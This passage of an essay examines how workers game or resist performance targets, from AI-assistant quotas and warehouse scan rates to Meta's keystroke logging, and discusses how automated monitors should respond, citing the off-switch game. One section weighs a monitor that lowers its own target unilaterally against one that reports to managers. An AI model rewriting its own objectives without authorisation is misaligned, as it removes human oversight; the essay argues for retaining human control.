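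The quota got people to try the assistant, and by the end of June, 59.1% had used it at least once. But much of the activity looked like quota-filling. Among staff who used the assistant in a given month, 12% sent exactly 200 queries and 95% sent no more than 220. Each workday early in the month accounted for about 3% of the month's queries, while each of the last few workdays accounted for 7% to 8%. Also, 31% of the queries were repeats or unrelated to work.

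In July headquarters halved the quota to 100 because branches reported that staff found 200 queries time-consuming and difficult to produce. Headquarters had not looked at the usage data or the content of the queries. It announced the change in a memo, which some branches treated as binding and others as a guideline. Of the 42 branches in the study, 19 switched in July and eight more switched later in the year. The other 15 were still enforcing the old quota in December.

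This confusion gave the researchers a comparison group. Suppose queries fell by 40 per person in branches that had just switched and by 11 in branches that hadn't. The 11 presumably reflects something that affected the whole company, such as a holiday, so the lower quota explains the other 29. The study's estimates use the same logic across all the branches and months:

| Outcome per person per month | Effect of the lower quota |
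|---|---|
| All queries | −28.7, or 30% of the average |
| Repeated or off-task queries | −26.0 |
| Work-related queries that weren't repeats | −2.7, not statistically significant |
| Queries with the highest score for relevance to the person's job | +11.5 |
| Sales, for sales staff only | +7% |

About 90% of the lost queries were therefore repeats or unrelated to work. The share of such queries fell from 31% under the old quota to 18% under the new one. The pile-up moved to exactly 100 queries, the number sent by 11% of active users under the new quota, though a quarter now sent more than 110.

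Noise can't explain a pile-up that moves with the quota. The misbehaviour reading is partly right, since many staff must have known they were sending pointless queries to avoid a warning or a fine. But the company eliminated most of these queries by changing the quota, without having to find out who was sending them. Useful queries didn't fall along with the pointless ones, which suggests that the higher quota hadn't mainly been teaching people to use the assistant.

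### How far to trust the result

These conclusions depend on how the researchers sorted the queries. They counted a query as a repeat only if the same person had sent an identical one earlier that month. An AI model classified each query as work-related or not from its text and details of the person's job, without using the date, the quota or the person's sales. Three people also labeled 1,000 queries, and the model's labels agreed closely with the majority's (a Cohen's kappa of 0.815, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

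This method probably misses some gaming. Someone who reworded the same question 50 times, or asked about medical devices without reading the answers, would appear to be working. A few repeats may also have been honest attempts to get a better answer, but repeats clustered near the monthly deadline and became less common under the lower quota.

The small average change in work-related queries also combines two opposite changes. Staff who had sent between 180 and 220 queries in at least one month, close to the old quota, sent about 20 fewer work-related queries, while other staff sent about 14 more. Some of the 20 may have been padding that happened to concern work, but the researchers couldn't see whether anyone used the answers, so the company may have lost some useful queries. When the researchers allowed each branch its own trend over time, the average loss of work-related queries grew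 to 8.7, about a quarter of the total decline.

The sales figures cover only the company's sales staff, more than 500 people in eight branches. The plausible range for the increase is wide, from about 1% to 14%, though leaving out any one branch made little difference. Saved time alone probably can't explain a 7% rise, because even if each pointless query took five minutes, 26 fewer would save only about two hours a month. The researchers suggest that staff may also have asked better questions or been less distracted at the end of the month, but they can't separate these explanations.

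The branches weren't randomly assigned to switch. Before the change, the branches that later switched averaged 88 queries per person per month, compared with 67 in those that never did. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but with only 42 branches a real difference could easily go undetected. The two groups had followed similar trends before the switch, which is reassuring. The researchers also shuffled the switching dates among the branches 1,000 times, and the real estimates for total queries, pointless queries and sales were far outside the usual range of the shuffled ones. Still, a branch that acts promptly on a memo might also be improving in other ways.

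The staff deserve some of the credit, because their complaints led headquarters to change the quota. The count of queries alone would have suggested that the quota was working. Somebody could have found the padding months earlier by reading the query logs.

### A relaxation test in the warehouse

The warehouse could improve on this accidental experiment by using a lottery. It might lower the target from 280 to 240 in half of its aisles, chosen at random, and then recount shelves and track injuries in all of them. Compared with the other aisles, there are several possible results:

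| Scans | Properly stored items | Injuries | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall | No change | No change | The higher target mostly produced padding |
| Fall | Fall | Fall | The higher target produced real work and also hurt people |
| Fall | Fall | No change | The higher target produced real work, with no sign of this hidden cost |
| No change | No change | No change | The target wasn't driving the pace, so missed targets may well be noise |

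In the second case, the warehouse would still have to decide whether the extra items justify the injuries. The third case supports the misbehaviour reading only weakly, because the higher target might have caused some other harm that nobody tracked, such as exhaustion at home.

"No change" in injuries can also mean the test was too small. If four in 100 stowers are injured each year, an aisle of 25 will have about one injury a year, so a month's trial would show almost nothing. Asking stowers about pain every week would give an answer sooner, if they felt safe answering honestly.

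A relaxation test also measures only the effect of the part of the target that the employer removes. Gong and colleagues couldn't tell whether a quota of 100 was better than no quota, because the company had introduced the original quota everywhere at once.

### When New York's police wrote fewer summonses

Sometimes workers relax a target themselves. In December 2014 a grand jury declined to indict a New York police officer who had killed an unarmed black man, Eric Garner, with a choke hold. Large protests followed, and some officers thought the mayor supported the protesters. Officers began issuing fewer summonses for minor offences such as drinking in public, and cut back much further after a gunman murdered two officers later that month. Their superiors ordered them to return to normal work by 16 January 2015, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In New York, major crime complaints fell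 when cops took a break* (2017).

The slowdown was an accidental test of whether all this activity was preventing serious crime. Sullivan and O'Keeffe (2017), in *Evidence that curtailing proactive policing can reduce major crime*, found that reports of major crimes such as burglary and felony assault fell during the slowdown and shortly afterwards. They concluded that aggressive enforcement of minor laws provokes more serious crime. If so, the summonses worked against the police's own goal of preventing it. Sullivan told PsyPost that the study could rule out under-reporting as an explanation but hadn't identified what caused the fall.

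Chalfin, Mitre-Becerril and Williams (2024), in *Does Proactive Policing Really Increase Major Crime?*, reanalysed the episode and rejected that conclusion. In a 2021 draft, they reproduced the basic result, with summonses down by about half and major crimes down by about 7% compared with the same weeks a year earlier. They then repeated the comparison for 11 other pairs of winters, when there was no slowdown, and six of those also showed a statistically significant change in major crime. The fall in 2014–15 was the largest of the 12, but the method evidently produces "effects" even when nothing unusual has happened.

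The slowdown also varied by precinct, with summonses falling by about 80% in some and by only 10% to 20% in others. If issuing fewer summonses had reduced serious crime, crime should have fallen more in the first group, but the drop in summonses was almost unrelated to the drop in crime. Crime also fell most indoors, where officers don't patrol, so it is hard to argue that they prevented it by spending more time on the streets.

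Chalfin and colleagues concluded that the slowdown caused no detectable change in major crime. A police department that used summonses to measure its work against serious crime would have recorded a collapse in performance, while serious crime stayed about the same or fell. But seven weeks may be too short for any harm to appear, and summonses could have other benefits, such as quieter streets, that a count of major crimes doesn't include.

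The officers were protesting against the city's leaders, not trying to make a point about the value of summonses. A department could reasonably have treated the slowdown as a breach of duty, but the results would still have been evidence about the metric.

### A target that people bunched at and that worked

Bunching doesn't prove that a target is bad. English hospitals faced strong pressure to treat emergency patients within four hours, and *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023) used the bunching of waiting times around that limit to estimate the policy's effects. The general method is to estimate how many patients would have left at each waiting time without a target, then compare this with the actual numbers, which pile up just before the limit and drop after it.

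The policy cut the time affected patients spent in the emergency department by 21 minutes, and mortality fell by 14%. An auditor could easily have taken the pattern for gaming, because doctors were evidently working to the time limit and admitted more patients to hospital, which is one way to get somebody out of the department on time.

The extra admissions don't seem to explain the lives saved. The researchers report in a VoxEU column that mortality fell more in groups of patients whose waits had shortened more, but not in groups with a larger increase in admissions. They caution that this comparison can't establish cause. The pattern fits the idea that the target saved lives by getting patients treated sooner, even if some of the extra admissions were unnecessary.

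Unlike a filled AI quota, a shorter wait helps the patient whatever the doctor's motive. A doctor who hurries only to meet the target may still treat a heart attack sooner, whereas an employee who asks a pointless question to fill a quota gives the company nothing. A target is therefore safer when people can't easily reach it without producing some of the intended benefit.

If the estimate is right, patients would have died if some hospitals had relaxed the four-hour limit to test it. The researchers could avoid such an experiment because they had data on deaths as well as waiting times, and they used the pile-up to estimate what would have happened without the limit.

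## What changes when people know the monitor learns from them

Stowers who see the warehouse lower its target after a slow month may conclude that working slowly benefits them. This is the main objection to treating slowdowns and gaming as evidence that a target is flawed. If slowing down or gaming the metric gets people an easier target, they have a reason to do it whether or not the target is flawed.

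In the earlier example, a slow shift with heavy stock raised the probability of a bad target from 20% to 60%, because stowers were six times as likely to be slow on such shifts if the target was bad. Suppose the stowers learn that slow shifts on heavy days get the target cut, and are now slow on 60% of those shifts whether or not the target is bad. A slow shift then leaves the probability at 20%.

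### Why a fast worker makes 80 units

People also have a reason to hold back if good results lead to a higher target. Suppose a worker earns $1 for every unit she makes above this month's target of 60. She can make 60 units without strain, and making x more is as bad to her as losing x²/80 dollars. If only this month mattered, she would make 100 units.

But the employer will raise next month's target by half of what she makes above 60. Next month is her last, so she will make 100 units then regardless of the target. Her gain each month is her bonus minus the cost of the extra effort.

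| Units this month | Gain this month | Next month's target | Gain next month | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | $0 | 60 | $20 | $20 |
| 80 | $15 | 70 | $10 | $25 |
| 100 | $20 | 80 | $0 | $20 |

She does best by making 80, because every unit above 60 earns her $1 now but costs her 50 cents next month. Economists call this the ratchet effect. The employer loses 20 units this month, and a monitor that learned from her output would underestimate her capacity by a fifth.

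### Two slowdowns in a machine shop

Donald Roy saw workers make this calculation every day during the eleven months he operated a drill in an American machine shop in 1944 and 1945. He kept a diary and didn't tell managers or workmates that he was studying them. *Deux formes de freinage dans un atelier de mécanique* (2000) is a French translation of his 1952 article.

The shop paid by the piece, at prices that varied by job, but guaranteed everyone a base rate of 85 cents an hour. Roy's piecework was worth at least that much in about half of his 1,351 hours. Its hourly value formed two separate clusters. Nearly three-quarters of the hours at or above the base rate were between $1.25 and $1.34, and 43% of the hours below it were between 35 and 54 cents.

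The upper cluster was at a ceiling the workers had set themselves. Jack Starkey, one of the best drill operators, warned Roy that if anyone turned in $1.50 worth of work an hour, the company would retime the job and halve the price. He said this had happened to two men who competed with each other until they reached $1.65. So on well-paid jobs the operators stopped at about $1.25 an hour and idled for the rest of the shift. By August, Roy was idle for about two hours of each eight-hour day on these jobs. From short trials at full speed on 20 jobs, he estimated he could have averaged $2.01 an hour.

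When a job seemed unlikely to pay about $1 an hour, workers barely tried, letting their output fall far below the base rate and collecting the guaranteed 85 cents.

Both slowdowns reduced output, but they had different causes. On the well-paid jobs, workers held back because they expected the company to cut a good price. A higher price would have made this worse, because they would have reached $1.25 sooner and idled for longer. On the badly paid jobs, a higher price might well have increased output. A monitor that compared output with the base rate would flag only the second slowdown.

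Roy pointed out that workers' talk of price cuts didn't prove that fear of cuts was holding them back. To test that, he said, somebody would have to remove the fear and see what happened. He also couldn't always tell by looking why a neighbour was idling, and had to ask whether the man had reached the ceiling or was stalling on a job that the company had not yet priced.

Those unpriced jobs are the closest parallel to a monitor that learns. The company timed new work before setting a price, and colleagues told Roy to work slowly until the price was set. He made 64 gear parts on the day of one such study, and 150 in seven and a half hours the next day, after the price was fixed. Because the workers knew what the data was for, the company was setting prices with some of its least reliable data.

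### A slowdown that won a higher price

For at least nine months, the men on Starkey's machine fought the company over a hinge part that paid 23 cents apiece. They made only two or three an hour and demanded 38 cents. By mid-August the company had raised the price to 28 cents and then to 31.

One of them, Al McCann, had said that a piece took 16 minutes. A few weeks later he gave up hope of another rise in the rate and turned up the machine's speed. He was soon finishing a day's quota in six hours, at more than five pieces an hour. At that speed, even the original rate of 23 cents a piece would have paid about $1.23 an hour, almost the workers' own ceiling.

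This supports the objection, because the slowdown led to a price rise of about a third on a job that could have paid well at the old price. But McCann doesn't seem to have been bluffing about the 16 minutes. He had worried about overheating the tools, and he regretted not speeding up sooner. The slowdown was evidence of what he sincerely but mistakenly believed about the job.

### Testing the ratchet effect

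Laboratory experiments have reproduced the effect. In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval found that people held back substantially when there was no labour-market competition, but hardly at all when there was. An employer who keeps raising requirements will presumably lose workers to one who doesn't. Roy's workmates had little of this protection because wartime conditions made it hard to change jobs and the unions had promised not to strike. A stower with only one warehouse within reach is in a similar position.

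Cardella and Depew (2018), in *Output restriction and the ratchet effect*, paid people by the piece for a real task and also found strong evidence that workers restricted their output. The study compared evaluating workers individually with evaluating them as a group. A group target should weaken the effect, because one person's restraint does little to keep the target down and everyone else shares the benefit. But in an earlier version of the paper, Depew and Cardella report that the effect returned when workers could communicate.

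Evidence from real warehouses is more reassuring for employers. *Complexity and the Ratchet Effect*, by Abeler, Huffman and Raymond, reports two field experiments with 3,000 warehouse workers paid under a complicated incentive scheme. The workers responded strongly to the incentives but showed only a very small ratchet effect. The published version, *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality* (2025), concludes that some features of the scheme were too opaque for workers to take into account, which led them to work harder than fully rational people would have.

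The ratchet effect therefore seems to depend on people understanding how their output changes their future targets. An employer could exploit this by making its monitor hard to understand. That may not work for long, since Amazon's warehouse workers already learn a good deal about the company's systems from one another online. The employer would also be getting extra effort out of people by keeping them confused about their own pay.

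### When the record goes quiet

An employer that worries about rewarding slowdowns may instead punish every visible sign of resistance, but people can respond by hiding their resistance. James Scott, who studied the Malaysian villagers who disguised a boycott as a busy season, later distinguished between public and hidden transcripts. The public transcript is what the powerful and the less powerful say and do in front of each other. The hidden transcript is what each group says and does out of the other's sight. The transplanters told farmers they were busy as part of the public transcript and kept their real reasons in the hidden one.

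Workers who know about a monitor will change how they behave around it, so it mostly records the public transcript. If their employer starts reading their chat messages, they will probably have frank conversations somewhere else.

As the earlier examples showed, when complaining is dangerous, a lack of complaints is weak evidence that a target is sound. A warehouse that disciplines a few people who complain creates that danger. The manager may then think discipline solved the problem, when it mostly removed a way of finding out about it.

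### What listeners did when they knew how an algorithm learned

People also adapt to learning systems when nobody is threatening them. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player and randomly assigned 750 people to different versions of the same task. They told half of them that they would get personalised recommendations at the end, and told the other half only that the study would use their behaviour to learn about people's music preferences.

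Participants first listened as they normally would. Before a second session, each read one of three descriptions of how the algorithm learned. The researchers controlled which songs the player recommended, so they could separate the effect of people's beliefs about the algorithm from the effect of the songs.

People who read that the algorithm relied mainly on likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as much as people who read that it relied mainly on listening time. Promising participants recommendations also changed their behaviour on almost every measure. This second effect is hard to explain as an attempt to please the researchers, which might account for the extra button use.

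In a survey afterwards, nearly half of the participants described adapting to the algorithms they use in daily life. Some ignored songs they liked to avoid getting too many similar ones, and others kept separate accounts for different moods. An algorithm that treated ignoring a song as a sign of dislike would be wrong about the first group.

The experiment is good evidence that people adapt even to a brief description of a system. But these listeners mostly wanted the algorithm to model them accurately, while a stower may want to mislead the monitor and has more at stake, so the experiment can't show how much or in which direction workers would adapt.

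### Trust and the cost of pretending

*User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) models a platform that announces how it will respond to people's behaviour and a user who chooses how to behave with that in mind. Such behaviour can help the platform at first, if they want similar things. But data collected under one algorithm no longer shows how the user would behave under another. A warehouse that learned from stowers under a target of 280 could therefore be wrong about what they would do at 240.

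They also show that giving the platform a longer list of possible explanations can make its results worse when users are strategic. This complicates the earlier advice to add missing objectives to a monitor's list. Once that list includes the possibility that heavy stock hurts people, a healthy stower can get a lower target by slowing down on heavy days. But leaving that possibility out would still be worse for a stower who really is injured.

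A platform could respond by tracking something users don't know about, but they may find out and adapt again. Cen and colleagues recommend instead making the algorithm trustworthy, meaning that it gives users no reason to act strategically and guarantees them at least some minimum benefit. Users who trust the system can behave naturally, which gives the platform better data. Cen and colleagues suggest offering users a choice of algorithms and ways to give feedback. Their argument is mathematical and doesn't show that an employer could earn that much trust from people it can dismiss.

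Pretending can also require people to act against their own preferences. *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (Araldo, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) studies a regulator that offers larger subsidies to people who need more persuading, for example to take public transport. Someone who already prefers the train could pretend to prefer driving. Earlier research usually assumed that she could report a false preference and be believed. In this model, the regulator learns from her choices, so she has to keep behaving like someone who prefers driving.

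Suppose she prefers the train by $3 a trip, and must drive ten times before the regulator offers her $2 for each train journey. She has given up $30 and needs 15 subsidised journeys to get it back. If she takes the train every time, the regulator will probably notice and withdraw the offer. Araldo and colleagues prove an upper limit on what a person can gain by pretending. The limit gets tighter as different kinds of people become harder for the regulator to tell apart, and simulations with data on London travellers showed the same deterrent effect.

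This is a good reply to the objection when pretending is unpleasant. It is much weaker for slowdowns, because a stower who fakes a sore shoulder gets an easier shift while she does it. Pretending has almost no downside for her unless she loses a bonus or finds slow work tedious.

### Meta's keystrokes and the head cameras

In 2026, two groups of workers objected to systems that learned from them, one openly and one mostly quietly. Meta announced in April that it would record employees' keystrokes and mouse movements to teach its AI models how people use computers, initially with no way to opt out. More than 1,800 employees eventually signed a petition against the programme, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). They worried that it would capture passwords and immigration documents, and some feared that it would help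 build their replacements.

In June, Meta let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or request an exemption. *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026) quotes the company's assurance that the data was "not used for any other purpose". Later that month, Meta suspended the programme after an engineer discovered that people across the company could access the data, including private conversations. Meta has indicated that participation would be optional if the programme returned.

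These employees had written down what they wanted, so no monitor had to infer it. The pressure got them the pauses, but the leak seems to have been the immediate reason for the suspension.

The other case involved two garment factories near Delhi. Workers there had to wear head-mounted cameras for two weeks in March and April, according to The Wire's *Told to train AI models, Indian workers fought back*, which draws on interviews with 20 of them. The startup Egolab.AI supplied the cameras because it wanted footage of skilled hands, which is valuable for training robots. In return, it offered factories free reports on workers' efficiency.

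The workers asked what the cameras were for and got no clear answer. Some opened one, put its memory card in a phone and found it had been recording their voices. When supervisors wouldn't let the workers stop wearing the cameras, they quietly took them off, or kept taking them on and off to spoil the footage. A manager said no worker wore the camera for a full eight-hour shift.

One woman took hers off because it hurt her head, while a tailor said he would have preferred not to wear his if he had known the footage might train a robot. Gaps in the footage would look the same in both cases, and an analyst could easily dismiss them as missing data or blame the workers for not following instructions.

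During the same period, workers at one of the factories went on strike over pay, and more than a thousand gathered outside the gate. They returned to work after the company agreed to raise wages. The strike is not evidence of a protest against the cameras, and people who strike over wages may not speak up about other problems. The factories dropped the camera trial soon afterwards without explaining why, so it isn't clear how much the quiet refusal contributed.

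### Promises, sacrifices and separate data

An employer could reduce the ratchet effect by promising not to raise targets when people do well. In the two-month example, a fixed target of 60 would lead the worker to make 100 units each month. The employer would get 200 units instead of 180 and pay $80 in bonuses instead of $50. The 20 extra units would cost $1.50 each, so the employer should make the promise only if each extra unit is worth more than that.

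Workers also have to believe the promise. Roy cites an engineer, John Mills, who recalled that the Western Electric Company was known for never cutting a piece rate. The company kept to this literally, but when a job paid too well, engineers redesigned it and the company set new terms for the "new" job. A convincing promise would have to cover changes like these and any software that automatically relearns what counts as a normal pace. Even then, it would only protect people who work fast, and wouldn't stop others from slowing down to get a target lowered, as the men on Starkey's machine did to get a better price.

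Another reply is to give more weight to deviations that leave the worker worse off. Those men don't clearly pass this test, because McCann didn't know he could have earned far more by working faster. At 16 minutes a piece, the pace he thought possible, the original price would have paid 86 cents an hour, one cent more than the shop's usual base rate. The size of a worker's loss is therefore informative only if the worker knew about it.

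The employer could instead separate the data it uses to improve the metric from the data it uses to judge individuals. If a slow shift could help correct the target but never lead to a warning, stowers would have less reason to hide their problems. The camera trial did the opposite, since the same footage could be used to train robots and to identify who was idle. Meta said it used its data for only one purpose, but the leak showed that such a limit also depends on who can open the files.

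Separation doesn't remove the ratchet effect. Roy's company set a price for each job, not each person, so his workmates would have had the same reason to hold back even if the records had been anonymous. They also pressured one another to stay below the ceiling. An employer that wants honest data therefore has to protect individuals from punishment and limit how far the group's results can be used against the group.

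## What the monitor should do when it cannot tell

Even an employer that protects honest workers well will sometimes have to respond to a slow week before anyone knows the cause. The stower has averaged 240 scans an hour, nobody has recounted her shelves, and her supervisor has to decide today whether to warn her. The supervisor can still choose sensibly by considering how likely each explanation is and how much harm each response would do if that explanation were true.

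Suppose the monitor's builders think there is a 20% chance the drop is noise, a 30% chance it is misbehaviour and a 50% chance the objective is flawed. The losses below are invented, and higher numbers are worse.

| Response | Loss if noise | Loss if misbehaviour | Loss if flawed objective | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanction her | 8 | 0 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Ignore the drop | 0 | 5 | 6 | 4.5 |
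| Ask her, and briefly relax the target | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1.6 |

The expected loss of a sanction, for example, is 0.2 × 8 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 6.6. Asking is the best of the three responses only if the objective is flawed, but it has the lowest expected loss because it never does much harm, while the other two can.

### Which numbers decide it

The losses of 8 and 10, from punishing someone who had bad luck or was reacting to a bad target, matter most here. If the builders become more suspicious of the stower but keep the ratio between the other two readings the same, a sanction beats asking only when the probability of misbehaviour is above about 74%.

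A milder sanction requires less certainty. If a warning expires after a month and the losses from giving it wrongly are only 2 and 3, the threshold falls to about 36%. The threshold for dismissal would be well above 74%.

The loss of 3 from asking a worker who is misbehaving could be too low. If her colleagues notice that slow weeks lead to easier targets, they may slow down too, a problem related to the ratchet effect. Raising that loss to 10 lowers the threshold to about 46%, but asking is still the best response at the original probabilities, with an expected loss of 3.7. Ignoring the drop is best when it is more than about 80% likely to be noise, as it may be after one slow week.

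A sanction can be better than asking when other people face urgent harm. Suppose the warehouse stores medicines, and a stower seems to be scanning one box ten times without checking the other nine. The wrong drug could reach a patient while her supervisor is still asking questions. If the loss from asking a careless stower is 30 instead of 3, the expected loss of asking rises to 9.7, and a sanction is better even though misbehaviour is only 30% likely.

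The supervisor should instead hold the boxes and move the stower to other work on full pay until somebody has checked them. The patient is in just as much danger if the stower made an honest mistake, and these steps prevent the harm without deciding whether the stower is to blame. The same urgency can favour workers. If stowers are injuring their shoulders this week, the warehouse should lower the target before it finishes investigating.

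Scan logs can't provide the probabilities in this example, so the expected loss of 1.6 is not a measurement. The calculation is more useful for finding out how sure a supervisor would have to be that the stower is shirking to justify a sanction. If these losses are roughly right, a supervisor who is less than 74% sure shouldn't punish her.

### What each response can reveal

An employer can also audit the work or refer the question to somebody more senior. The employer learns something different from each response.

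| Response | What the employer can learn | When it suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | Whether the rate recovers by itself | A small, isolated drop | A real cause continues |
| Ask | The reason, if the worker feels safe giving it | Somebody can act on the answer | Frightened people give safe answers |
| Audit | Whether the records match the work | Suspected false records | It shows what happened, but often not why |
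| Relax the target | Which activity the target was producing | Many people miss or pad the same target | Dangerous if the target protects people |
| Report upward | What the principal wants | Doubt about the objective itself | Managers may ignore the report |
| Sanction | Very little | A corroborated, knowing breach | It may punish the innocent and hide the next problem |

Employers should generally start with steps that are quick and easy to undo. Checking the maintenance log and the weight of the stock takes minutes and could explain the stower's week before anyone speaks to her. Recounting her shelves takes longer, but employers should do it before accusing her of false scanning. A relaxation test suits a whole aisle better than one person, since one stower's results vary too much from week to week.

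### Asking about what is missing

A monitor that asks managers whether they are happy with its objective will probably get a vague answer. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) presents a way for robots to ask about the specific things their teachers neglected.

In one example, someone teaches a robot arm to carry a mug of coffee. She consistently keeps the mug away from a laptop but pays little attention to how close it gets to people. The robot uses patterns in her demonstrations to identify what she taught well and what she taught poorly. A language model helps it identify things it can assume are irrelevant, such as an apple on the table. The robot then keeps what it has learned about the laptop and starts afresh on the distance from people.

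Next, the robot shows her two movements and asks which she prefers. It chooses the pair whose answer should reduce its uncertainty most, and tells her which feature to focus on. The probability that she prefers movement A to movement B is then

P(A) = exp(β × w × φ(A)) / (exp(β × w × φ(A)) + exp(β × w × φ(B)))

Here φ is the distance from people, w is how much she cares about that distance, and β is how reliably she answers. If both movements keep the same distance, P(A) is 50% whatever w is, so the robot would learn nothing from her answer.

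In simulations, starting afresh on the neglected features beat the standard method by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a user study, starting afresh and telling people what to focus on both significantly improved what the robot learned, and each made the other more effective.

Merker and colleagues' robot questions the person who taught it. In a warehouse, the monitor would question the managers who set the objective, not the stower. It could ask them to choose between 280 scans an hour with four injuries a year per 100 stowers, and 250 scans with two injuries. But it shouldn't tell them to think only about injuries, because under the formula above, a manager who chose 280 because of a delivery contract would then seem to prefer more injuries. To learn how managers trade off scan rate against injuries, the monitor has to assume they are weighing both.

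The monitor should ask the stower a different question, such as whether heavy stock slowed her down on Tuesday. Fear makes her answer harder to interpret. Suppose half of all slow stowers are in pain and, when it is safe to speak, 90% of those in pain and 20% of the others say they are in pain. A "no" then lowers the probability that she is in pain from 50% to 11%. If fear reduces those rates to 30% and 10%, a "no" lowers the probability only to 44%. A "yes" from a frightened stower still raises it to 75%.

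An employer could get franker answers by having someone with no say in discipline ask every stower in the aisle, and by keeping the answers out of individual files. It could also tell them what it changed as a result, because people who see no change have little reason to answer carefully next time.

### Why doubt is a reason to defer

*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, examines when a robot has a reason to let a person overrule it. The robot can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to decide. The action is worth U to the person, but the robot doesn't know U. Acting has an expected value of E[U], and switching off is worth 0. If the person knows U and chooses well, she will allow the action only when U is above zero, so waiting has an expected value of E[max(U, 0)], which is never less than either alternative.

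Suppose a monitor is about to send 25 warnings and estimates a 60% chance that they are worth +10 to the warehouse and a 40% chance that they are worth −10. Sending them is worth 2 on average, and dropping them is worth 0. Showing them first to a manager who always knows the right answer is worth 6, because the manager would send them only if they help. If the monitor were certain the warnings were right, showing them to the manager would add no value, so its reason to defer comes from its uncertainty.

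Even if the manager chooses wrongly 20% of the time, asking her is worth 4, which is better than sending the warnings. In this example, asking is better as long as her error rate is lower than the probability that the warnings are a mistake, which is 40%. If the monitor were 95% confident that the warnings were right, she would have to be wrong less than 5% of the time for asking to be better.

A monitor's confidence can rest on bad assumptions. If its builders ruled out heavy stock as an explanation, it could assign a 95% probability to 25 stowers shirking and little value to asking anyone. A warehouse therefore shouldn't use the monitor's own confidence to decide whether a human reviews its warnings.

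*Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), by Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, proves that when people aren't perfectly rational, a robot that infers and follows their real preferences can do better than one that obeys every order literally. Suppose a manager orders a warning for everyone below 280 scans an hour, forgetting that six people started on Monday. A monitor that inferred what he wanted would leave out the new workers.

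That benefit depends on the robot having a good model of what people want. If the model leaves out something they care about, a robot that overrides orders can do worse than one that always obeys. The paper suggests a middle course that leans towards obedience. It also suggests treating early disagreement as a sign that the model may be wrong, because a robot with a sound model has little evidence to set against its first few orders and should rarely disagree with them.

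In both papers, the person giving the orders is also the person whose preferences count. A monitor that defers to a manager lets her decide, but she may not care about the stower's shoulder. The argument for deference is a good reason to leave the decision to people, but it also makes it more important who those people are.

### Reporting a doubt or rewriting the target

Suppose most of the workers in an aisle slow down whenever the stock is heavy, while the shelves remain accurate. One monitor lowers its own target to 250. Another keeps the target and sends its evidence to the operations manager and the safety officer, listing the explanations it considered and what it can't measure, such as pain.

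A monitor that rewrites its target gives stowers relief the same day, and no manager can suppress the report. Managers sometimes have reasons to suppress one. Some at Amazon, for example, reportedly edited workers' hours to improve their own figures.

But the monitor may have misunderstood the slowdown, and stowers who learn that its target moves automatically can lower it by working slowly. There is also nobody to hold responsible if customers' orders arrive late or a stower is injured at 250, because no person decided that 250 was acceptable. And a monitor with the power to lower its target after a slow month could raise it to 300 after a fast one, so even workers who would welcome the cut have good reason to oppose that power.

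The warehouse can get most of the speed without giving up control. It could authorise the monitor in advance to lower the target by up to 10% on days with heavy stock, for no more than two weeks, after which a named person has to decide. The warehouse could also withdraw that authority.

Reporting works only if somebody has to respond. If the report goes only to the manager who chose 280, he can ignore it with few consequences for himself. The report is harder to ignore if it also goes to a safety officer and the workers' representatives, with a deadline for a written reply.

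### Amazon's AI leaderboard

Amazon faced a similar choice in 2026 when it measured how much its software engineers used AI. An internal leaderboard, Kirorank, scored staff on their activity on Kiro, the company's AI platform for developers. *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026) reports that some employees set AI agents to work on unnecessary tasks to climb the rankings, which used computing capacity that Amazon had to pay for. Amazon closed the leaderboard and said it had been a beta dashboard, not a formal or approved tool.

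Closing the ranking was an easy decision because it rewarded activity that had no value in itself. Deciding what to do with the underlying metrics was harder, and in October Amazon chose to keep them. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) publishes a memo telling engineers that long-term outcomes are the best measure of their work. Because outcomes can be slow to appear and hard to isolate, the company has sometimes counted AI use or code changes instead. The memo calls these metrics "deeply flawed" and warns that using them as targets could do harm, but says they correlate well with the outputs that matter.

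A correlation doesn't show that more AI use would help any particular team. Strong teams may simply adopt new tools earlier, in which case pressing a weak team to use more AI would only raise its costs. The correlation may also weaken if engineers start to believe their careers depend on the numbers.

The memo's advice to managers is better than its defence of the metrics. According to the memo, managers should look at the teams that use AI least to find out why, and check whether the heaviest users are delivering correspondingly more. Engineers whose work doesn't benefit from AI should document the reasons and tell their managers, and the memo describes this as a finding rather than a fault in the engineer. This is close to treating low use as evidence about the tools.

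Engineers may not report that AI didn't help, though. Neely (2026), in *A finding, not a failing (Amazon)*, points out that those who do may also be in the group that managers are watching for low use. His commentary offers no evidence that engineers have kept quiet, but the concern is reasonable. The memo says people who don't adopt AI are falling behind, and Tilo notes that it doesn't say whether the metrics count in performance reviews or promotions. Amazon also wants more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week, which makes adoption a target even though the memo warns against that.

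### What delivery platforms learn from couriers

Food-delivery platforms have had to interpret resistance for years, mostly without being able to see the couriers. Dasgupta, Carbery and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic management and worker agency*, interviewed 17 managers with experience of ten platforms. The managers said they often discovered couriers' tricks by chance, such as when one courier completed an implausible number of orders.

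Managers usually checked first whether their own systems were at fault, then tested other explanations, for example by asking a restaurant whether the courier had collected the food. Their tolerance depended on how the business was doing as well as on the evidence. One manager recalled that in 2015 and 2016 nobody cared about fraud because the company was growing. The same manager said that if couriers stopped work without notice, the company might assume that a competitor was paying more.

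The platforms learned a good deal from resistance, mainly how to prevent it. Some couriers marked food as delivered when it wasn't, which left customers without dinner and cost the company refunds. So one platform introduced a two-digit code to confirm each handover, and such incidents fell significantly.

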